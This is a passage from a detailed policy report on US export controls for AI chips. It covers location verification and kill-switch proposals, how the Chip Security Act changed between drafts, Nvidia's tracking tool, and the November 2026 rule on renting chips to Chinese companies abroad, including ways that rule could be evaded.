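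A chip may also fail to respond for innocent reasons, and investigating takes staff. Suppose the system covers 1,000 data centres, and network faults cause 5 percent of them to fail the test each month. Visiting every one would take 600 inspections a year, about a third of the number of end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025. The unsigned outline recommends comparing repeated tests over hours or days before flagging a chip. Officials could then ask the owner for an explanation and visit only if the failure remains unexplained.

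These limits make the system more useful for finding suspects than for proving a crime. CSET expects it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings have received too little attention. IAPS expects it to deter companies that fear getting caught, but a government willing to be caught could probably get around it.

### Chips that stop in the wrong place

The system described so far only reports the results of location tests. A chip that fails a test in Shenzhen keeps working, and American officials cannot go and collect it. A location lock would make the chip slow down or stop unless a recent test had confirmed that it was in an approved place. IAPS compares the idea to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region.

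A lock could slow the chip's exchange of data with other chips instead of shutting the chip down. This would hinder the training of large models but leave the chip usable for smaller jobs.

A lock would make a smuggled chip less valuable to its buyer, so it could discourage smuggling even when nobody caught the smuggler. It would also need much better protection than a reporting system. Disabling the reporting software still gives a warning, because the chip stops replying, but someone who disables a lock in a Chinese data centre gets a working chip and may not care about being detected.

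A chip that locks when too much time has passed since its last successful test needs a reliable clock that the owner cannot turn back. It must also prevent tampering with the rule that makes it stop.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related design called offline licensing, in which a chip would perform operations only while it held a valid digital licence. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the owner could not show where the chip was. The paper presents this as a possible future system that would need strong protection against physical tampering, potentially by a state.

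Another design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. The processor could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and a protective enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years once work began, and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the verification methods they studied to need years of research.

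Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, and it opposes adding them, Transformer reports. The Chip Security Act, the main bill in Congress on location checks, would not require a kill switch or a location lock, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill.

Location reporting could therefore be ready much sooner than a secure lock. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that Nvidia could introduce location reporting in as little as six months, since it mainly needs new firmware and servers. A secure lock may need changes to the chip's design, and major design changes typically take two to three years.

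Mistakes would also do more harm in a locked system. A false alarm could stop a lawful data centre in the middle of a job, whereas in a reporting system it leads to questions for the owner. If several landmark servers failed at once, many customers could lose their computing power. The unsigned outline therefore recommends testing the location system thoroughly before adding automatic slowdowns.

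## Should location verification be required by law?

A legal requirement would close the main gap in Nvidia's voluntary tracking software, which is that a smuggler can decline to install it. Congress is close to passing such a requirement, the Chip Security Act. But the Act might not make chips report their location, because the Commerce Department could accept on-site audits instead. Its effect on smuggling would depend mostly on the rules Commerce writes.

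As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law. According to Eastland, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it, with few changes, in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. They were expected to release the final text within days, and Congress still had to pass the bill.

The description below therefore follows an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June. Lawmakers circulated revised language in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the final wording may differ.

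### What the Act would require

The Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country Commerce adds.

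The Act covers chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, and equivalent products that have a different number because, for example, they include encryption. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards would be exempt regardless of speed, as would ordinary processors and chips that mainly route network traffic.

The Act does not direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. In the Gatekeeper case, Lenovo thought its first order was for an American user, so those chips could have shipped without a location verification mechanism.

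A "chip security mechanism" doesn't have to be electronic. The June text gives Commerce four options:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips.
- Periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. American companies must show that they keep secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.
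- Location checks that time signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Confusingly, the bill calls the company's confirmation an "attestation". It is a statement by people, not the secret-key check that a chip performs.

Commerce makes the choice after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and it can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept a written confirmation from a large American cloud company in Germany, for example, but demand timing tests from a new one in Malaysia.

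Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require everyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. Inspections and timing tests both need such a record, but the Act permits Commerce to keep one without requiring it.

Breaking the rules would count as an ordinary export control violation. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

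If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the deadlines in the June text would fall as follows.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 (210 days) | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 27 September 2027 (270 days) | Commerce publishes proposed rules |
| 31 December 2027 (one year) | Commerce issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms |
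| 31 December 2028 (two years) | Commerce reports on possible stronger mechanisms |
| 31 December 2030 (two years after that report) | Last date for Commerce to require the stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

### From a firm mandate to a flexible one

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the original bill on 8 May 2025. A House version followed a week later, led by Huizenga with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists eight House members behind that version, four from each party.

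The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives listed audits and company certifications as alternatives. By late August, a later House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had extended the deadline to a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The table compares three versions of the bill. The March column relies on passages quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

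| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | Any permitted mechanism | Any permitted mechanism |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report suspected diversion | Required | Required | Commerce may include it |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

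The reporting duty also changed. As proposed in 2025, it would have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, had a different user, or had been tampered with. In the later versions, the duty applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

This trigger is broader in one way, because a chip that merely stops answering could set it off once the owner has had time to fix the fault. It is also narrower, because a server that moved from its approved site in Malaysia to an unapproved one in Thailand might never lead to a report. Under the June text, Commerce could also leave the duty out.

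The House passed a version of the defence bill without chip restrictions comparable to the Act's, so Huizenga's amendment was apparently left out (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). In July, senators planned to include the Act in the manager's amendment, a package of changes the bill's leaders put together, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

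In November, scrutiny of Nvidia's links with Megaspeed gave the effort new momentum. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed.

The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers by mid-November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Late changes were still possible. Eastland notes that Nvidia and the White House had got another chip measure removed from the defence bill a year earlier.

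### More exports for the same risk

Supporters see verification as a way to sell more chips as well as catch smugglers. According to the opening findings of the 2025 Senate bill, Washington can loosen its export rules and allow larger, faster shipments to friendly countries if it can detect diversion. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued similarly in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

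Suppose a new cloud company in Malaysia orders 10,000 chips, and Commerce thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company is a front. If Commerce approves the whole order at once, the expected loss is 1,000 chips.

Now suppose the seller delivers the chips in batches of 1,000 and sends each batch only after location verification shows that the previous one is in Malaysia. A front company that diverts its chips immediately gets only one batch, so the expected loss falls to 100 chips. Commerce could approve ten times as many such orders for the same total expected loss. The benefit shrinks if the front company keeps everything in Malaysia until the last delivery arrives.

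Some sellers already want to offer tracking in exchange for export approval. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, now needs licences for sales there under the November 2026 rule. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

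A law would also let careful sellers insist on tracking without losing orders to less careful rivals.

The Act does not require Washington to relax any export rules, which weakens this argument. Commerce's report to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible rules, but Commerce could recommend none. Exporters would then bear the cost of verification without getting easier access to foreign markets.

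### Can chipmakers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The quotation is from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

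By then the bill allowed audits, a long-established way to count equipment. The June text also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. The association's objection therefore applies to signal-based location checks, not to every method the Act permits.

Audits also pose a practical problem because they require many visits. If 1,000 foreign data centres each needed two audits a year, auditors would have to make 2,000 visits, more than all the end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025. Private auditors could do most of the work, but they would need supervision.

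Foster disputes that signal-based checks are infeasible. In November, he recalled that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the measures in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster is one of the bill's leading sponsors, so he has an interest in the checks being feasible.

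Nvidia's next step makes his account more believable. On 30 November the company announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

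Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Even if every monitored chip were a B200, their combined computing power would equal that of about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 1 percent of the world's AI computing power on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

The tool also has technical limits. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but it cryptographically verifies a chip's identity only on Blackwell and newer chips. TecnoAndroid adds that the number of chips covered does not show how well the tool detects diversion.

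Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Location checks now appear feasible for new Nvidia chips whose owners cooperate. It is unclear from the announcement whether they would work against an owner who cheats. The Act would also cover other designers, such as AMD, which would need a similar tool or have to rely on audits.

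Nvidia's policy does not make a law redundant, because it covers foreign neoclouds but not the universities, ordinary companies and resellers that also buy chips. Nvidia could also drop the policy if it began to reduce sales. However, the company can start before the end of 2027, and it can stop supplying a customer without proving anything in court.

### Back doors and kill switches

Opponents also worry that if the US government can access a chip, a hostile government or criminal might learn to access it too. That access could be through a back door, which is a hidden or built-in way to bypass a system's normal protections, or a kill switch, which lets someone disable a device remotely.

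The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* supports this with the history of the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration promoted this chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave government investigators built-in access. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

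The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that users could get around the back door, whereas the Center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through it. The chip worked only if each message carried a data field that let investigators recover the key, and a 16-bit checksum protected that field. Such a checksum has just 65,536 possible values, so a user could use trial and error to find a fake field that passed, then encrypt calls that investigators could not read. The episode still points to a problem for the Chip Security Act, but it is better evidence that owners can evade a mandatory control than that outsiders can hijack one.

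The danger of a verification mechanism depends on what it lets an outsider do. A timing test cannot slow or stop a chip. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia's software only reads data from the servers, through a program whose code anyone can inspect. Some risk remains because any software that communicates with the outside can contain bugs. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would also be valuable to spies.

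A kill switch would be much more dangerous than location verification, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down many data centres at once. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building one into a chip would help hackers and hostile states. He distinguished a kill switch from the feature that finds a lost phone, which is optional for the owner.

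The June text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (limits on where a chip will work) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring them either. Opponents have some reason to see the Act as a first step, because the 2025 Senate bill would have required Commerce to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function and of verifying what chips compute, and then to mandate whichever methods it found appropriate.

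Foster has also told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill next year. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to a location lock than anything in the present Act.

### China's complaint about the H20

The dispute has already affected Nvidia's business in China. On 31 July 2025 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, the weaker chip that the American government had just agreed to let it sell there again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

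Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. The Chip Security Act was still only a bill, so it could not have changed the H20. The summons shows that even a proposed tracking law can give a foreign government a reason, or a pretext, to discourage purchases. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it may have welcomed the pretext.

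China's reaction is poor evidence of how other customers would behave. A cloud company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates may dislike American monitoring but still prefer a monitored Nvidia chip to the alternatives. Rudometkin worried that the new licence rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but he was ready to accept tracking if it got orders approved.

The Act would also apply to chips exported lawfully to China, because the June text covers exports to any foreign country. If Commerce licensed H200s for a Chinese company, the chips would need a location verification mechanism, and the company might have to admit auditors or let the chips respond to signals from an American server. This matters less for now because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China.

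### Is the bill too weak?

Some critics think the Act requires too little. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". That wording would let Commerce order surprise audits, but it would also let Commerce accept a visit that the company had known about for months, which would give the company time to prepare replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

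Rehman also objects to the deadlines, which industry pressure may have lengthened. They are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. But the longest series of deadlines adds up to four years, and Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year or two. Rehman would also make the record of chip locations mandatory.

The June amendment is weaker than the March committee text that Rehman criticised. The March text required the mechanisms to enable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June amendment required this only to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations. If the department did not want strict verification, it could weaken the requirement by recommending something mild.

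The largest gap is chips already sold. The rules would apply when a company exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so a server that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stayed with its owner would not need a location verification mechanism. If the owner later sold it within Malaysia, the sale could bring it under the rules, but someone planning to smuggle it to Shenzhen would be unlikely to comply. The Act would also do nothing about chips that smugglers have already brought to China.

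If smuggling continues at the rate of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, smugglers could bring in another 280,000 chips during the year before the rules take effect. High prices in 2026 suggest that they may now be delivering fewer.

### What would settle the argument?

Almost nobody in this debate defends smuggling, and Nvidia now supports some tracking. The remaining disagreements are narrower than they sound, and evidence could resolve most of them.

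A trial could test whether signal-based checks work against cheats. Commerce could recruit data centres in several countries and pay testers to move chips secretly, relay signals and tamper with the software. If the system caught 59 out of 59 independent attempts, Commerce could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar ones. The trial should also count false alarms at honest sites. A state with better equipment than the testers might still evade the checks.

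Independent security researchers could test whether a particular location verification mechanism makes a chip easier to break into, provided Nvidia gave them access to the firmware as well as the server software. They could not determine what a future Congress or Commerce Department will demand. A clause forbidding kill switches would reassure people who fear such demands more than another technical review would. Supporters of verification who want to keep the option of disabling smuggled chips would probably oppose the clause, and testing cannot settle that disagreement.

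Customers' purchases would be the best evidence of lost trust. If foreign neoclouds cut their orders of Nvidia chips after the tracking requirement began, and similar customers not subject to it didn't cut theirs, that would support the industry's warning. The comparison will be difficult because the November licence rule affected many of the same companies at almost the same time.

Supporters promise that location verification would lead to more exports. Licence records could show whether Commerce approved verified buyers faster, or for larger orders, than similar buyers without verification. If not, verification would only be a burden on honest buyers, and the case for requiring it would depend on how much smuggling it prevented.

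How much discretion to give Commerce depends partly on how much one trusts it. Industry wants flexibility because circumstances differ between customers and countries, while critics such as Rehman fear that Commerce will use that flexibility to do very little. The proposed rules will show which mechanisms Commerce accepts for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia, whether audits are unannounced, and whether anyone has to report a chip that stops responding.

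## Can export controls stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad?

Export controls can probably stop a well-known Chinese company from openly renting thousands of restricted chips from a large cloud provider. They are less likely to stop one that hides behind an intermediary or spreads its work over many small providers. Until November 2026, US rules barely restricted either kind of rental, so a company in Shenzhen that could not lawfully buy an H100 could usually use one in Malaysia remotely.

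A chip's location matters little to someone who only wants its output. The customer uploads data and instructions, then downloads the result, such as the weights of a trained model. A 40-millisecond delay between Shenzhen and Johor hardly slows training, because the chips exchange most of their data with one another inside the data center. The main drawbacks are that the customer must trust the operator with its data and that the operator can cut off its access.

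### Why renting was mostly lawful

The EAR cover exports of goods, software and technology, and a company can rent out a chip without sending the customer any of these. BIS adopted this view in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

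The headquarters test covered chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether a server in Malaysia could be "for" the Chinese company that rented it. The industry generally assumed that it could not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then emerged in Southeast Asia to serve customers in China.

BIS now claims that some of this business was always illegal. In its view, a chip was "for" a Chinese company if that company was to use more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight note that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". As recently as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) had told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop, as long as they otherwise complied with the EAR.

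The 50 percent test also gives odd results. A data centre that imported 1,000 H100s to rent 600 of them to a Chinese company needed a licence, but one that imported 20,000 could rent the same company 5,000, or eight times as much computing power, without one.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Good figures on how many restricted chips Chinese companies rent abroad are scarce. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* names Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that the region's data centres could lawfully supply, but gives no quantities. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad before a new rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

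Import figures suggest that the rental trade is large, but they don't show how much Chinese customers rented, because they also include chips for local users, American cloud companies and smugglers. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* says that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would predict. Megaspeed alone had the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at its sites when Nvidia counted them.

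### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it instead of BIS, according to BIS (2026). WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence to send controlled chips or servers to data centres outside the United States if it knows that the data centres provide, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS calculates the total by adding up the TPP of the chips that these customers can use.

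Linked data centres count as one towards the limit, so an operator can't stay under it by putting half of a customer's chips in a second, connected building. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as sites networked to work as a unit by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data.

The licence requirement still applies after delivery. Suppose a cloud company in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for a local carmaker and a year later rents them to ByteDance instead. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, so the cloud company must get a licence first. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

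Suppliers should hold records of the data centre's KYC checks, and these records must cover whether people or companies in China directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The checks also have to look past the immediate customer. Holland & Knight explain that the rule covers a company outside China that rents chips to train models for a Chinese one. If the data centre withholds this information and the supplier ships anyway, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

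An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the system must only make recommendations, so one that generates new content does not qualify.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may face restrictions on future purchases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this grace period.

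The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to exports and to transfers within those countries, whatever the chips are for. Officials will decide case by case, considering how well each country controls exports and cooperates with BIS on enforcement. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

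Suppliers to the exempt American companies must instead send BIS monthly reports. National Law Review (2026) says these must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. But WilmerHale notes that the limit on renting has no exception for American operators. An American cloud company could therefore receive servers in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one if it planned to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba.

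### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

A data centre can make up to 758 H100s available to Chinese customers without a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750. The limit is lower for Blackwell chips because they are faster. The Blackwell TPP values below are approximate and based on Nvidia's ratings, which are slightly higher for chips in large racks than in ordinary servers.

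| Hardware | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit | Most complete machines within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 rack | about 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks of 72 chips |

A frontier training run needs far more than 758 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s about four months at peak speed. With 758, it would take more than four years at peak speed, or more than ten at a more realistic 40 percent of peak.

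A Chinese company could still train a smaller model without anyone applying for a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100. With 758 H100s, that would take about five months. V3 is well behind today's frontier, but a model like it would be useful. The company could also use the chips to run existing models or test ideas for larger ones.

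WilmerHale nevertheless calls the limit "notably low", because the abandoned diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence. Many ordinary commercial contracts will exceed the limit.

The rule's effect also depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. WilmerHale describes a total for all the companies the rule covers, so ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit. National Law Review and Katten refer to access for "a company", which could leave the same data centre within the limit. BIS could settle this when it responds to public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

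### How a customer could get around it

A Chinese company could rent from several unconnected providers. It would need 14 to get 10,000 H100s if each stayed at or below 758 chips. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites might turn them into linked data centres. But a company that wants to answer users' questions with a finished model, or run hundreds of small experiments, can easily divide the work.

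Each provider would see only its own contract and could honestly report that it was within the limit. BIS would have to collect customer records from all 14 to find the total. The monthly reports wouldn't help, since they cover shipments of hardware to American-owned recipients.

A customer can also conceal who it is. A front company that rents chips needs less preparation than one that buys them, because it doesn't have to lease a machine room or take delivery of hardware. It might be a software start-up in Singapore with a real office, a local director and a Chinese backer who appears in no public register. Because the rule covers control as well as ownership, a careful operator has more to ask customers about, but the rule provides no way to check their answers.

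Intermediaries make the problem harder. A data centre may rent its chips in bulk to a cloud company, which rents them to a smaller company, which trains a model for someone in Beijing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not give operators the right to learn about their customers' customers. Operators will have to renegotiate these contracts or take the risk.

An operator may need only a few minutes to reassign the capacity of 1,000 chips to another customer, much less time than it takes to transfer the hardware, and no customs officer or freight company sees it happen. A location test would not reveal the change either, since the chips stay where they should be. The supplier's warning means the operator can't later claim not to have known the rule, but BIS has to find out about the change some other way.

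The exception for recommender systems is hard to police for a similar reason. A cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. An operator can check who owns a customer without looking at the customer's work, but to confirm that a cluster only runs recommender systems, someone has to inspect the software or monitor what the chips are computing. Customers may object, sometimes for good reasons.

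The new limit appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because the licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. American authorities can, however, demand records from these data centres without asking another government.

### What can BIS do to a foreign operator?

The US Export Administration Regulations apply to a data centre in Jakarta as they do to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that operators who only house other people's servers might be liable. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have the same trouble collecting a fine from the data centre as from the reseller.

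BIS can best deter cloud companies by threatening their future chip purchases, since putting a company on the Entity List would largely end its supply of Nvidia hardware. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats will have less effect on an operator that already has all the chips it wants and expects to earn back their cost from Chinese customers within two or three years.

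### Why renting is easier to police than smuggling

A company that hides its identity to rent chips has to keep up the deception for as long as the rental lasts, while a smuggler only has to do so for a few weeks, until the goods arrive. Each month of the rental produces another invoice and payment, and the operator's systems record who logged in and how many chips they used. Any of these records, or an employee who has seen them, could expose the false customer.

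Rentals on this scale also involve enough money to notice. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 758 H100s costs about $17 million a year. Renting 10,000 would cost about $220 million, and the chips would draw around 16 megawatts with cooling. A limited number of companies can supply that many chips from one site, and inspectors can visit the buildings because they don't move. A rental at the 758-chip limit is harder to detect from outside, since its 95 servers need only about 1.2 megawatts, a small part of a modern data centre's power.

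Late discovery also does less damage with rented chips than with smuggled ones, which the buyer keeps. If BIS discovers a hidden Chinese tenant in Malaysia, the operator can close the account the same day. The tenant keeps any models it has already downloaded but loses access to the chips.

Allowing some renting would give Chinese companies less reason to pay smugglers and keep the chips where a friendly government can inspect them. But it could also give Chinese laboratories all the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them. In principle, BIS can try to keep the benefits and limit this risk by licensing only some customers, as long as it can tell which ones are safe.

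### Customer checks and audits

The Commerce Department had already proposed customer checks in January 2024, before the November rule. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and the providers would have had to report any who trained a large AI model that could be used maliciously. The proposal would have covered the world's largest cloud companies, but not an independent Malaysian competitor with its own servers.

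Later in 2024 BIS introduced Data Center Validated End User status for foreign data centres. Besides the inventory logs and reports already described, the scheme required a customer list, a security plan and inspections, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*. Under a later version of the conditions, reproduced by CustomsMobile, approved operators had to get BIS's permission before training certain advanced models for customers based outside a list of countries. They could still rent out chips to run models.

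The November rule abolished the scheme, so BIS lost a ready-made system of inspections, although it can write similar conditions into individual licences. The new limit is easier to apply in one respect. It is based on the number of chips, so nobody needs to know what kind of model a customer is training.

An audit could compare the capacity a data centre has with the capacity it has sold. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year to sell. Suppose that, according to its equipment logs, the chips were busy for 95 percent of that time, or about 83 million hours, but the site invoiced customers for only 60 million. The remaining 23 million hours equal about 2,650 chips working all year, more than three times the limit if they are H100s. The auditor would then ask who used the chips during those hours.

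This method finds customers that the operator has left out of its records. It does not reveal whether a recorded customer is a front, so an auditor would still have to examine the largest accounts. The logs also need protection from tampering, because an operator that falsifies its invoices might falsify the logs too.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give these controls a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes the EAR, to cover foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other technologies through cloud services. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill has some bipartisan support but has not become law.

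BIS has now acted without it, and an operator could ask a court to decide whether export law covers renting out a chip at all. The government's position is strongest for new shipments, because it has long set conditions on where exported chips go and who uses them. It looks weaker for servers that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences are meant to lift.

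A new law would remove much of that doubt and could extend to data centres in the United States, but it would not help BIS find a hidden customer.

### First responses in Asia and from industry

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that his government could help the US check local companies, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use the country to get around them. Singapore also tracks how data centres on its territory deploy advanced chips, which could give American inspectors a starting point.

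Wong expected the effect on trade to be manageable. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were used there, because most went directly to other countries. He was more concerned about local companies that need the chips. According to The Straits Times, Singaporean cloud companies need the new licences to import servers, while their American rivals do not. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, was discussing with US officials how to keep supplies open for legitimate businesses.

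Malaysia has more to lose, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply. Shortly before the rule came out, he had said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help officials spot a data centre that has imported more chips than it can run, but officials would also need customer lists to find Chinese tenants.

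The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the rule and argued that it would backfire on the United States. Data-centre operators face a more urgent problem, because those that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February to get a licence, reduce the capacity they supply or end the service. BIS has not promised to decide on applications by then.

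## Do the controls work if many chips leak?

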